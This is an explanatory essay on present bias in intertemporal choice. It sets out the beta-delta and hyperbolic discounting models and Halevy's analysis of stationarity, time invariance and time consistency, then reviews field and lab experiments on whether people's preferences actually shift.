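# Present bias: the evidence, and whether it reflects a real shift in preference

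## What present bias is and how it differs from ordinary impatience

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, beyond what a steady dislike of waiting would explain. It typically appears when someone sincerely makes a plan and then drops it when the day arrives. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that on February 1 virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would be inclined to put the work off, even though the delay adds an hour.

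However strongly an impatient person wants pleasant things soon and unpleasant things late, they can still rank the two April dates the same way in February and in April. Present bias concerns a change in that ranking, which impatience alone does not produce. Telling the two apart takes a little algebra, beginning with the model economists used for most of the twentieth century.

### Discounting at a constant rate

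In the discounted utility model, a person values a plan by adding up the utility (roughly, the well-being) of each period, after shrinking each amount according to how far away it is:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period from now, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Some economists instead use a discount rate ρ, where δ = 1/(1+ρ). If δ is 0.99 a week, a pleasure next week counts for 99% of the same pleasure today, and one a year away counts for about 59%. Under this model, called exponential discounting, each further week of delay reduces the remaining value by the same 1%.

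If δ is constant, the choice between a smaller reward and a larger, later one depends only on their sizes and the time between them. Suppose a smaller reward x arrives in t weeks and a larger reward y arrives d weeks after it. Their values today are δᵗx and δᵗ⁺ᵈy. Dividing both by δᵗ leaves x and δᵈy, so t doesn't affect the choice. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in their review of the field, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe this as a kind of evenhandedness about time.

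Suppose someone must choose between $100 and $110 a week later, and for simplicity each dollar gives one unit of utility on the day it arrives. With a weekly discount factor of δ = 0.99, the $110 is worth about $109 today, so it is better than $100 now. If the two payments are four and five weeks away, they are worth about $96 and $105 today. The $110 is worth more by the same proportion however far away the two payments are, as long as they stay a week apart.

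A person who discounts at a constant rate has no reason to revise a plan merely because time has passed. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrated this with calendar years. Under a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who reconsiders in 1957 confirms the earlier plan. Strotz also proved that no other way of discounting by distance from the present guarantees this. The result assumes that the discount factor δ does not change over time. Economists use "stationarity" for discounting equal delays equally on a given day, and "time invariance" for applying the same rule every day. Together these give time consistency, in which the person ranks the same dated options the same way whenever the question comes up.

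### An extra discount on everything that is not now

The β–δ model, which economists also call quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds one number to the sum:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor β multiplies the value of every future period once, however distant the period. The weights on successive periods are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. If β equals 1, the model reduces to exponential discounting, and if β is below 1, the person is present-biased. Ericson and Laibson (2018) note in their handbook chapter *Intertemporal Choice* that estimates typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1, so the weights drop sharply between now and the next period and decline only gently afterwards.

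If β is 0.8 and δ is still 0.99 a week, the $110 due next week is worth 0.8 × 0.99 × 110, or about $87, today, so the person takes the $100. When the payments are four and five weeks away, they are worth about $77 and $84, and the person prefers the $110. β shrinks only the later reward in the first choice, but it shrinks both in the second and so cancels out. After four weeks, with β and δ unchanged, the person is again comparing $100 with $87 and takes the $100 they had planned to pass up.

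The April job works the same way with costs. With δ at 1 and β still at 0.8, the seven hours count as 5.6 in February and the eight hours as 6.4, so the person prefers the seven. On April 1 the seven hours count as the full 7 while the eight still count as 6.4, so the person postpones.

Present bias does not always cause a reversal. In the money example, the person reverses only because the ratio of the payments, 100/110 or about 0.91, lies between βδ (0.79) and δ (0.99). An offer of $130 next week would be worth about $103 today, and the same person would wait for it whether the payments were near or far. Someone who chooses consistently in one pair of choices may therefore still be present-biased.

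Two features of the model matter for testing it. The formula doesn't specify how long "now" lasts. With weekly periods, money that arrives tomorrow counts as immediate, but with daily periods it is already discounted by the full β. Ericson and Laibson list how soon "now" is among the field's open problems. They also stress that the model concerns the timing of pleasures and pains, not the timing of payments. A payment that goes straight into a savings account gives its owner little to enjoy that day, so the dollar example is only a way to simplify the arithmetic.

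### The hyperbolic curve, and impatience without bias

Psychologists described a similar pattern with a different formula. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward t weeks away is its size divided by 1 + kt, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. The weekly discount rate falls steadily as the delay grows. With k at one eighth, the first week reduces the reward's remaining value by about 11%, the fifth by about 8%, and the fifty-second by less than 2%.

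This curve also produces reversals, but at a different time. With k at one eighth, $110 next week is worth about $98, so the hyperbolic discounter prefers $100 now. They still prefer the $100 when the payments are one and two weeks away ($89 against $88), although neither is immediate. At two and three weeks both are worth $80, and when the payments are further away the $110 is worth more. The hyperbolic discounter therefore switches to the $100 two weeks before it is due, whereas the β–δ discounter still prefers the $110 at one and two weeks ($86 against $79) and switches only when the $100 is available immediately. The difference arises because β applies the same extra discount to every delayed reward, while the hyperbolic discount rate keeps falling as the delay grows.

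A very impatient person with no present bias would take the $100 today, like the present-biased person. If δ is 0.8 a week and β is 1, the $110 next week is worth $88 to them today.

| Discounter | $100 now | $110 in 1 week | $100 in 4 weeks | $110 in 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, no present bias (β = 1, δ = 0.99) | $100 | **$109** | $96 | **$105** |
| Present-biased (β = 0.8, δ = 0.99) | **$100** | $87 | $77 | **$84** |
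| Very impatient, no present bias (β = 1, δ = 0.8) | **$100** | $88 | **$41** | $36 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 1/8) | **$100** | $98 | $67 | **$68** |

*Value today of each payment, to the nearest dollar; bold marks the choice within each pair.*

The very impatient person takes the $100 however far off both payments are, and never has reason to regret a plan. This person is the more impatient of the two, valuing $100 a year away at less than a tenth of a cent, while the present-biased person values it at about $47. A single choice between money now and more money later cannot tell them apart, since both take the $100. That requires a second choice, either between two payments further in the future or between the same two payments when asked again on a later day.

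### Knowing about one's own bias

Economists call present-biased people sophisticated if they correctly foresee their future present bias, and naive if they believe it will be gone by next time. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the example of a task that a person can put off to show how much this difference matters.

Suppose someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film to do it. The films improve each week, so the person would lose 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of pleasure, depending on the week. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1.

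Suppose a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays, and doing so means missing a film worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 to them, in that order. Without present bias, they write it on the first Saturday, when they lose least. A naive person with present bias gives future losses half their weight (β = 1/2). On the first Saturday they compare losing 3 now with half of 5 next week, and go to the cinema, certain that they will write the report next Saturday. They postpone again on the second Saturday, when they compare 5 with half of 8, and on the third, when they compare 8 with half of 13, each time with the same belief. They write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best film.

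A sophisticated person reasons backwards. They know they would postpone on the third Saturday, so if they don't write the report on the second, they will write it on the fourth. Missing the fourth film would cost them half of 13, which is more than the 5 they lose by missing the second, so they would write on the second Saturday. Knowing this, they can safely see the first film, and they finish the report one week late instead of three.

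Foresight does not always help, though. Suppose the same person has a coupon for one of four films, which show on successive Saturdays, starting today, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Someone without present bias waits for the last. The naive person plans to wait too, but gives in on the third Saturday, since 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, and so would take the second film (5 against half of 8). Foreseeing that as well, they take the first and worst film today (3 against half of 5). O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks like this the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one. Whether acting earlier helps depends on whether the cost or the reward comes first.

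Most people probably fall somewhere between these types. Economists write β̂ ("beta-hat") for the β that a person expects to have in future. It equals the true β for a sophisticated person and 1 for a naive one. A partially naive person, who knows about the problem but underestimates it, has a β̂ in between. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) illustrates the extremes with two smokers. The sophisticated smoker says, "I won't quit smoking next week, though I wish I would", while the naive one expects to quit next week, despite many years of failed attempts. Only people who at least partly foresee their own present bias have a reason to restrict their later choices.

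### From Samuelson to the β–δ model

Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted utility formula in a 1937 article on the measurement of utility. As Frederick and colleagues recount, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and disavowed any connection between the formula and welfare. Economists adopted the formula almost at once, largely because it was simple and looked like the familiar one for compound interest.

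Nearly twenty years later, Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. He concluded that in general they will not. He suspected that most people are born with a discount function that overvalues the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to behave as though they had a constant discount rate. In his account, people who never learn to do this and never notice their inconsistency are spendthrifts. Those who notice it can either bind themselves in advance or choose only plans they will follow.

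In the 1970s the psychiatrist George Ainslie began to report that pigeons that chose a small immediate reward over a larger, later one would switch to the larger one when both were further off. Ainslie proposed that value falls in inverse proportion to delay, 1/t. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur later changed this to 1/(1+kt), which keeps an immediate reward from having infinite value.

Phelps and Pollak introduced the β–δ formula in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968) to model how much one generation saves for the next, with β as the weight that the living give to all their descendants relative to themselves. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied it to one person's choices over a lifetime, treating the person's self in each period as a separate player in a game against the later selves. The formula approximates a hyperbolic discount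 curve while keeping most of the mathematical convenience of a constant discount rate. Laibson's example is a person who wants to start saving hard next year but, when next year comes, wants to wait another year. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin named this trait "present-biased preferences".

Ainslie has long been unhappy with the economists' version, and argues in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that they chose it more because it is tractable than because it fits experience. The complaint has some merit, since a single step in discounting at the present is a crude picture of how desire grows as a reward gets closer. But that simplicity is useful for testing, because it gives a clear prediction of where a reversal should occur.

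A harder problem is that, under either curve, other explanations can account for the same choices as present bias. Strotz deliberately left out risk and uncertainty to isolate the issue, but people who study real choices can't. Someone with no present bias and a δ of 0.99 might think any payment not made today has a one-in-five chance of never arriving. That person would value every offer exactly as the present-biased person in the table does, and make the same two choices. Someone else might take the $100 because rent is due this afternoon, or because a week that starts now feels longer than a week next month. Another might think the $110 is the better choice all along but find immediate cash too hard to refuse. And a person who revises a plan after four weeks may have learned something in the meantime.

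Ericson and Laibson prefer the broader term "present-focused preferences", partly because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. Psychologists have not settled the matter either. Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2025), in *Time's Influence*, reviewed 78 empirical studies of present bias and found that researchers still interpret its origins in various ways. People do reverse their choices as rewards come near, but researchers dispute how often their preferences have changed and what else could explain the reversals.

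## When a reversed choice shows a change of preference

Researchers use "preference reversal" for two different observations. In a static reversal, a person making both choices on the same day chooses the smaller reward when it is immediate, but the larger one when both rewards are delayed by the same additional time. In a dynamic reversal, a person chooses one dated option in advance and the other when the earlier date arrives. Only a dynamic reversal involves changing an earlier choice. The present-biased person in the last section, who takes $100 today but plans to hold out for the $110 a month from now, has not contradicted themselves, since these are different payments on different dates.

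Most experiments nevertheless look only for static reversals, because one session is enough to find them, and researchers then treat these reversals as a sign that the person will break plans later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, identified the assumptions behind that inference and tested it on students.

### Three choices about the same two sums

Suppose a researcher offers the same person three choices:

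- The near choice, on 1 March: $100 that day or $110 on 8 March.
- The advance choice, also on 1 March: $100 on 29 March or $110 on 5 April.
- The final choice, on 29 March: $100 that day or $110 on 5 April.

Stationarity means that a person ranks two dated rewards by their sizes and the time between them, however far away the rewards are. The near and advance choices both offer $10 more for waiting a week, so someone with stationary preferences who waits for the $110 in one also waits in the other.

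A time-consistent person ranks the same two dated rewards the same way whenever they are asked. The advance and final choices are between the same two payments, so someone who is time-consistent and prefers the $110 when asked on 1 March will still prefer it on 29 March.

A person has time-invariant preferences if, on any day, they rank rewards the same way when the delays from that day are the same. The near and final choices both offer $100 immediately or $110 in a week, so a person with time-invariant preferences who takes the $100 on 1 March will also take it on 29 March.

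Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose stationarity and time invariance hold, and on 1 March a person plans to wait for the $110 on 5 April. By stationarity, they would also wait in the near choice, because the sums and the gap are the same. By time invariance, they would still wait if offered the near choice four weeks later. That is the final choice, so they keep to their plan, as time consistency requires. The other two proofs work the same way. Each property means that two of the three choices match, so if two properties hold, one choice matches both of the others, and those two must match each other.

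The properties therefore never fail one at a time, because if a person's three answers are not all the same, one differs from the other two. Which answer differs determines the kind of reversal. The present-biased person of the β–δ model takes the $100, plans to wait for the $110, and takes the $100 on the day. The advance choice differs from the other two, so there is both a static and a dynamic reversal. Someone else might take the $100 on 1 March, plan to wait in April, and then wait as planned. They show the same static reversal but never break a plan. A third person might wait in both choices on 1 March and then take the $100 on 29 March, breaking their plan even though their answers in the first session showed no reversal.

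A static reversal therefore predicts a broken plan only if time invariance holds. The β–δ model and the hyperbolic curve both rely on that assumption, and a researcher who observes people only once cannot test it.

### Changed rankings and changed rules

"Preference shift" can mean a change in how a person weighs delays or a change in how they rank the two dated payments. In the β–δ model, the person applies the same weights each day, counting delays from the moment of choice. Halevy calls this "stopwatch time", a term borrowed from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. The ranking still changes, because on 29 March the $100 gets full weight for the first time.

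A person's discounting rule can also change. Suppose someone with no present bias has a weekly discount factor that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 during March. On 1 March, $110 in a week is worth $104.50 to them, so they would choose it over $100 that day. On that day they discount every future week at the same rate, so they plan to make the same choice on 29 March. When 29 March comes, $110 in a week is worth only $93.50 to them, and they take the $100. Like the present-biased person, they have changed their ranking of two dated payments, but because their discount factor fell, not because the $100 was near. They would now take the smaller sum even if both payments were a month away, whereas the present-biased person would still wait.

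In this example, a researcher who saw only the advance and final choices, and assumed a fixed rule, would conclude that β is below 1. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, shows that the same drift can also produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a person foresees on 1 March that they will be less patient at the end of the month, perhaps because rent will fall due. They wait in the near choice, take the $100 in the advance choice, and take it again on the day. A researcher who saw only the first session would find them more patient about now than about later and put β above 1. Yet both people grew less patient, and neither has present bias. The distinction matters in practice because measures that shield people from immediate temptation do not help someone whose patience has changed for other reasons, and may leave them worse off.

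A failure of time invariance need not mean that anything in the person has changed, either. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. They had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and know they will have a glass in nine days. They want a glass today but don't want one in ten days, because they will have had one the day before. When the tenth day comes, they still don't want one.

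This person keeps to their plan, so time consistency holds. They treat wine today differently from wine in ten days, so stationarity fails. By the theorem, time invariance must also fail, and it does, because they want wine today but do not want it on day ten. Their taste for wine stays the same throughout, though, because they always like a glass after a dry day and never like one the day after a drink.

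Schwarz concludes that time invariance is a stronger condition than it looks, because it ignores what comes before and after the reward. It assumes what economists call separability, meaning that the value of a reward on one day does not depend on what happens on other days. Halevy says in a footnote that the paper imposes no such restriction, but Schwarz disagrees. The proof itself seems sound, since it only compares answers, and the wine drinker's answers obey the theorem. Separability is assumed when someone interprets a failure of time invariance as a change in taste. Schwarz would define preferences over whole histories, including the past. On that definition, the wine drinker's preferences satisfy both invariance and consistency without being stationary, so the theorem no longer holds.

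The objection is strongest for food, drink and tiring work, because what people consumed or did yesterday plainly affects what they want today. It also applies to money, since how much a person wants $100 today depends on what they have earned and spent in recent weeks.

### Halevy's classroom experiment

Halevy ran the experiment in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. The students had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. Each student filled in lists of 12 lines. On one list, each line offered a choice between $100 now and a sum a week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. The switching point is the smallest sum for which a student preferred to wait. Another list moved the $100 to four weeks away and the other sum to five weeks away. Four weeks later, the students again filled in a list that offered $100 immediately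 or another sum after a week. These lists gave a switching point for each of the near, advance and final choices. Another set of lists used $10 in place of $100.

The present-biased person from the last section would take the $100 on every line of the near list. On the advance list they would switch at $102, and four weeks later they would again take the $100 on every line.

Paying people based on both an advance choice and its revision can affect what they choose. In the main study, Halevy told students at the start that they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide which of the two choices counted. A cautious student might then have given the same answers both times to hedge against the toss. In a second study, with a gap of five weeks, students knew only that there would be a second part, and the later choice alone determined what they received. This removed the reason to hedge,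 but the chance to choose again came as a surprise. The results were much the same, so hedging probably doesn't explain why so many students kept to their plans.

Of the 149 students who began the main study, 130 finished. Halevy dropped 13 whose answers gave no usable switching point, mostly because they switched back and forth, leaving 117. The second study ended with 59. The table sorts participants by which properties their three $100 switching points satisfied exactly.

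| Properties that hold | Example of switching points (near, advance, final) | Main study (117) | Second study (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $103, $103, $103 | 35% | 37% |
| Time invariance only | $106, $103, $106 | 10% | 10% |
| Stationarity only | $103, $103, $106 | 21% | 20% |
| Time consistency only | $106, $103, $103 | 13% | 5% |
| None | $106, $103, $108 | 21% | 27% |

*Shares from Halevy; the switching points are invented examples.*

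About 48% of the students in the main study and 42% in the second were strictly time consistent. The shares rise to 60% and 56% if differences of $1 are ignored. Few of the inconsistent students fit the β–δ pattern, in which choices are time-invariant but non-stationary and present-biased. In the main study, 12 students made time-invariant but non-stationary choices, and only three of them were present-biased. The other nine were more patient in choices that involved the present than in choices between later dates. In the second study, five of the six students in this group were present-biased.

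Exact matching is a strict test, since a present-biased student whose choices varied by a dollar or two would be placed in the bottom row. Allowing for this does not change the result much. If every student in that row whose choices could fit the pattern is counted as present-biased, the total is at most 14 of 117 in the main study and 12 of 59 in the second.

Choices in the first session also predicted later choices poorly. On the first day, 22 students in the main study showed a static reversal in the present-biased direction, but eight of them kept exactly to their plan four weeks later. Between the advance and the final choice, 37 students became more impatient, of whom at most 14 had shown the static reversal. Another 24 became more patient, and a split of 37 to 24 is not statistically distinguishable from an even one.

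The averages show the same pattern. With $10 at stake in the main study, students on average wanted $10.59 to wait a week in both the near and the advance choice, so there was no static reversal on average. When the date of the advance choice arrived, they wanted $10.72. On average they broke their plans, but they had also become more impatient than when Halevy asked them the same question a month before.

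Halevy offers two explanations for the failures of time invariance. The first is risk, which fits the students who were non-stationary but consistent. A student who does not quite trust the experimenters will take $100 today rather than wait, but may be willing to wait from week four to week five, assuming the experimenters are still around in week four. If they are, the student has no reason to revise the choice. A student who expects to miss tutorials late in term has the opposite pattern. About half of the non-stationary but consistent students showed each pattern. The *Supplement to “Time Consistency”* (2015) gives some support for the role of trust. In a small 2009 trial with $10 stakes, four of the 28 students in the first wave were non-stationary but consistent, compared with none of the 30 in the second. Halevy suspected that trust had grown between the waves, and in later rounds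 posted the consent forms two days ahead.

The other explanation is a shortage of cash. In the main study, 25 students took the $100 on every line of either the near or the final list. A strongly present-biased student would also do that, but on both occasions, and only four of the 25 had time-invariant choices. The students seem more likely to have been short of money on one of the two days. The 25 included 18 of the 37 students who became more impatient. Halevy had no information about the students' finances, though, so extreme impatience is only a proxy for a shortage of cash.

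Setting these 25 aside raises the share of consistent students from 48% to 55%. Of the remaining inconsistent students, 15, or more than a third, were stationary on the first day and never extremely impatient, so neither explanation covers them. Some may have been careless or indifferent between nearby sums, but 13 were still inconsistent when Halevy ignored differences of $1.

### Cash shortage in Nigeria

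Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, repeated the exercise with people whose finances they could follow. The 240 participants came from farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria, which interviewers were already visiting every week to ask about health and money. Participants completed a convex time budget task, dividing a budget between an earlier and a later date instead of picking one of two payments. Each had ten vouchers, worth 200 naira apiece on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one. A full set was worth about three days' wages.

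In April 2012 participants divided their vouchers between the next day and a month later, and also between two and three months later. Two months later, interviewers returned without warning, showed people their earlier division and let them change it.

About 37% of participants made the same division all three times. Roughly 44% changed their plan and 43% violated stationarity, but only 24% did both, and only 10% did both in the present-biased direction. A present-biased static reversal only weakly predicted who would break their plan. Of those who showed one, 42% later moved vouchers to the earlier date, against 28% of everyone else.

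Janssens and colleagues then asked whether money troubles could account for the mismatch. If people can neither save nor borrow, a foreseen shortage should already make them impatient in the advance choice, and they should stick to that choice. An unforeseen shortage should make them break a plan even though they showed no static reversal. The researchers looked at participants who had little access to informal credit and had also lost more than 80% of their household's financial wealth between the rounds. Of these, 47% broke their plans towards the earlier date after first-round choices that were stationary or not present-biased, compared with 18% of the others. For foreseen shortages, the differences mostly ran in the predicted direction but were too small to distinguish from chance.

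This is better evidence for cash shortage than Halevy's, because it rests on records of what people owned and could borrow. But it cannot show that the shortage caused the revisions, since households that lose most of their savings may differ in other ways. The low count of present-biased participants is also weaker evidence against the β–δ model than it might seem, because the earliest payment came the next day. If "now" means today, the model predicts no reversals in this experiment. Halevy's immediate payments avoid that problem.

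### How stable patience is from year to year

Whether time invariance fails often enough to matter depends on how steady people's patience is. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, studied people who came to a Boston centre for free tax help in 2007 and 2008. Each person made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller, sooner payment. About 55% preferred $35 now to $50 in a month, but only about 40% preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven, a clear static reversal for the group. The estimates were practically the same in both years, with β at about 0.71 and monthly δ at about 0.95.

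Time invariance therefore held for the group as a whole, but individuals were less consistent. Among the 203 people with usable answers in both years, 73% of choices were the same, but the correlation between a person's β in 2007 and in 2008 was only 0.36, and for δ it was 0.25. Meier and Sprenger consider correlations of this size high by the standards of personality research, but they mean that a person's measured present bias in one year only moderately predicts it in the next. Some of the instability must be noise, because three switching points cannot pin down two parameters precisely.

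Changes in income, employment, family size and tax refunds explained almost none of the movement, which led Meier and Sprenger to suspect error. This may not conflict with the Nigerian result, because annual tax records cannot show whether someone was short of money in the week they chose, a kind of shortage that Janssens and colleagues could come closer to observing. Meier and Sprenger also point out that a β–δ discounter can have perfectly stable preferences and still break plans. They did not offer anyone the same dated payments twice, so their data cannot show how often people broke their plans.

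Later studies have found more drift, though not in a common direction. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, used a sample meant to represent all Danish adults. In 2009, 413 people took part, and 182 of them did so again in 2010. The average β in 2009 was 1.002, which indicates almost no present bias. By 2010 the average annual discount rate had fallen from 10.9% to 7.5%, and β had fallen to 0.989. They conclude that preferences were dynamically inconsistent even though people had discounted at a constant rate in 2009. They infer this from the estimated discount functions and did not observe anyone revising a choice.

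Wiegand, Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway followed students at the University of Oregon through seven surveys over 12 weeks. The students chose between tickets for earlier and later draws for a $300 prize. In a numerical version of the theorem, the change from an advance choice to the final one equals the gap between the near and advance choices plus the change in the near choice over time. The researchers could therefore split the students' broken plans into a part due to static reversals and a part due to drift. Drift accounted for 72%. The students became steadily less patient, unlike the Danes, who had become more patient. Wiegand and colleagues do not treat this as a general law. They suspect either a local change in that group over those weeks or an effect of answering the same questions repeatedly.

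In an earlier version of the study, Holloway (2024, *Essays on Human Behavior*) found that the students could tell fairly accurately whether their own choices had been drifting. This makes it harder to explain the drift as entirely random error.

Group averages can hide much of the change in people's preferences. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) uses daily choices by 2,266 people during 2020. Their patience and time consistency varied from day to day, partly in line with the daily change in national Covid-19 hospitalisations, but comparisons of averages between survey waves suggested little change.

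## Evidence from choices about money

Most of the evidence on present bias comes from choices about money, and the earliest came from questionnaires. In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), Richard Thaler asked people to imagine a prize they could have immediately and to name the later sum that would be just as good. Their answers implied higher annual discount rates for short waits than for long ones, and for small prizes than for large ones. Ainslie and Haendel (1983) also reported static reversals.

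A β below 1 would produce both the falling rates and the reversals, but so would the inconvenience of collecting a later payment. Suppose someone doesn't mind waiting, but wants $5 for the trouble of collecting any payment they can't take home on the spot. Instead of $100 today, they will want $105, whether the wait is a month or a year. That is an annual rate of about 80% for the month and 5% for the year. They will also take $100 today over $104 in a month, yet prefer $104 in two months to $100 in one, because both of those payments involve the same $5 of trouble. A researcher would record a static reversal and a β of about 0.95.

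### Which way the errors run

Extra trouble in collecting later payments, or doubt about whether they will arrive, makes people look more present-biased than they are. The usual remedy is a front-end delay, in which the researcher postpones the earlier payment too, perhaps by a week, so that both take the same trouble to collect. But β then applies to both payments and cancels out, so the choice can't be used to estimate it. To estimate β, a researcher must still offer some payments today and make them no easier to collect than the others.

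A shortage of cash can raise or lower estimates of present bias, because people who are short of cash today look present-biased and people who expect to be short later look future-biased.

Another error comes from assuming that $200 is worth twice as much to a person as $100. If each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, this assumption makes people seem more impatient than they are. Suppose the value of money to someone is its square root, and that they have a monthly δ of 0.95 and no present bias. They will want about $111 in a month to give up $100 today. A researcher who assumes that value is proportional to the amount of money will estimate their δ at 0.90. The researcher would also estimate a β of 0.9 as 0.81 but a β of 1 correctly as 1, so with this kind of curve the error exaggerates present bias but doesn't create it.

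Borrowing and saving hide present bias in choices about money. Suppose someone with a few hundred dollars in the bank can have $100 now or $110 in a month. Even if they want to spend $100 today, they can choose the $110 and withdraw $100 from the bank, which leaves them almost $10 better off. A person with a β of 0.5 should therefore choose the same as a person with a β of 1, and both people's choices would reflect the bank's interest rate. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) write that researchers should be surprised to find any present bias over money among people with even modest savings or credit. Experiments can reveal it only if people treat the experimenter's money as separate from the rest of their finances, as though they would spend each payment on the day it arrived. Economists call this narrow bracketing.

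### Dividing a budget between two dates

Andreoni and Sprenger devised the convex time budget, the task that Janssens and colleagues later used in Nigeria, to measure discounting and the curvature of value together. Let x be the dollars a person takes on the sooner date and y the dollars they leave for the later one, k periods afterwards. Each dollar given up on the sooner date buys 1 + r dollars on the later one. The value of c dollars is cᵅ/α, which is a straight line when α is 1 and curves more as α falls. Someone who has divided a budget to their liking can't gain by moving another dollar, so the last dollar on the sooner date must be worth as much to them as the 1 + r dollars it would buy later. If the sooner date is today, this means

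(y/x)¹⁻ᵅ = βδᵏ(1 + r)

If the sooner date is in the future, β drops out:

(y/x)¹⁻ᵅ = δᵏ(1 + r)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives β. It equals y/x when the sooner payment is today, divided by y/x when both payments are in the future, with the result raised to the power 1 − α.

The table shows how to calculate all three numbers from three choices by an invented person. Each budget pays $20 if the person leaves all of it for the later date.

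| Choice | Sooner payment | Later payment | y/x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interest, both dates in the future | $10.00 | $10.00 | 1.00 | δᵏ = 1 |
| 25% interest, both dates in the future | $7.11 | $11.11 | 1.56 | α = 0.5 |
| 25% interest, sooner date today | $7.95 | $10.06 | 1.27 | β = 0.9 |

Without interest, the person splits the money evenly, so they have no general impatience. The 25% interest rate raises y/x to 1.56, and since 1.56 to the power 0.5 is 1.25, α must be 0.5. When the sooner payment moves to today, y/x falls to 1.27. The ratio 1.27/1.56 is 0.81, and its square root, 0.9, measures the person's present bias, which leads them to bring forward 84 cents. Real choices don't fit the equations exactly, so researchers fit the equations statistically to many choices.

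In January 2009, Andreoni and Sprenger gave 45 such budgets to 97 first- and second-year students at the University of California, San Diego. The sooner payment came that day, a week later or five weeks later, and the later payment followed after another 5, 10 or 14 weeks. They tried to make today's money no more convenient than later money. All payments, including same-day ones, were cheques delivered to the students' locked campus mailboxes. Each student also received a $10 fee, half on each date, so those who put all their money on one date would still get two cheques. Students addressed their own envelopes and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. They were given Andreoni's business card, with a promise that he would deliver any missing payment by hand. In a survey, 97% said they trusted that the money would come.

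The students set aside roughly the same amount for the sooner date whether it was that day, a week away or five weeks away. Andreoni and Sprenger estimated β at 1.004, and their other methods gave values up to 1.028. A β slightly above 1 means slightly more patience when the sooner date is today than when it is later. The annual discount rate was about 30%, much lower than the rates above 100% common in experiments that use lists of choices. The estimated α was 0.92, which makes the utility function close to a straight line. With so little curvature, a β of 0.9 would have cut the ratio of later to sooner money by nearly three quarters, so present bias that large should have been easy to see.

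The same students also filled in ordinary lists of choices, and showed much less present bias on them than earlier studies had found with lists. That suggests the careful payment procedure, rather than the new task, explains the result. But about 70% of the students' budget choices put everything on one date, and 36 of the 97 students never divided a budget at all. Their choices provide little evidence about curvature except that α is near 1, and students who were using outside savings or credit could have made the same choices.

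Andreoni and Sprenger also acknowledge a drawback of their precautions, which is that a cheque in a mailbox is not quite immediate. They point out that if present bias is a visceral response to rewards within reach, a delay of a few hours could have concealed it.

### How soon the money has to arrive

Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tested that possibility with 494 adults from Kibera and Kawangware, two poor settlements in Nairobi. They made all payments through M-Pesa, a mobile money service the participants already used. In some morning sessions, same-day payments reached people's phones as they finished, and a shop across the street would exchange the money for cash. In other sessions, same-day payments arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours later. Within each session, payments on later dates arrived at the same time of day as same-day payments.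 This made the money equally easy to collect on every date, and 98% of participants expected both of their payments to arrive on time.

People allocated 47.7% of their budgets to the sooner date when it was the same day and the money arrived immediately, compared with 44.9% when it was two or four weeks away. When same-day money arrived in the evening instead, the shares were 43.6% for the same day and 42.9% for the later dates. The estimates of β were 0.90 to 0.92 with immediate payment and 0.98 to 0.99 with evening payment, a statistically significant difference.

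The extra 2.8 percentage points amounted to only 11 to 17 US cents, because the budgets were 400 or 600 shillings, about $4 or $6. The effect was also far from universal. About 61% of people had an estimated β below 1 with immediate payment, compared with 55% when payment came in the evening, a difference that could be due to chance. Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers ran the immediate sessions in 2015 and 2016 but the evening sessions only in 2016.

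Other explanations fit the Nairobi results less well. Cash shortage is unlikely to explain them, since the immediate group included fewer people who seemed short of money than the evening group did, and people with at least 1,000 shillings in the bank had much the same β as others. Nor did most participants use the experiment as a savings account. Some of the budgets offered to double, triple or quadruple money within two to four weeks, but only about 14% of the people with bank savings left everything for the later date in all of these choices.

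That is good evidence of narrow bracketing, but it leaves a puzzle for the β–δ model, in which β applies to the timing of pleasure, not of payment. A person who receives $4 at noon instead of 6 p.m. will rarely get much more pleasure from it that day. Perhaps a few hours do affect what people with little money can eat or buy. Otherwise, participants must have been responding to the money itself as a reward. On either reading, "now" lasts for a few hours at most.

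### Putting the estimates together

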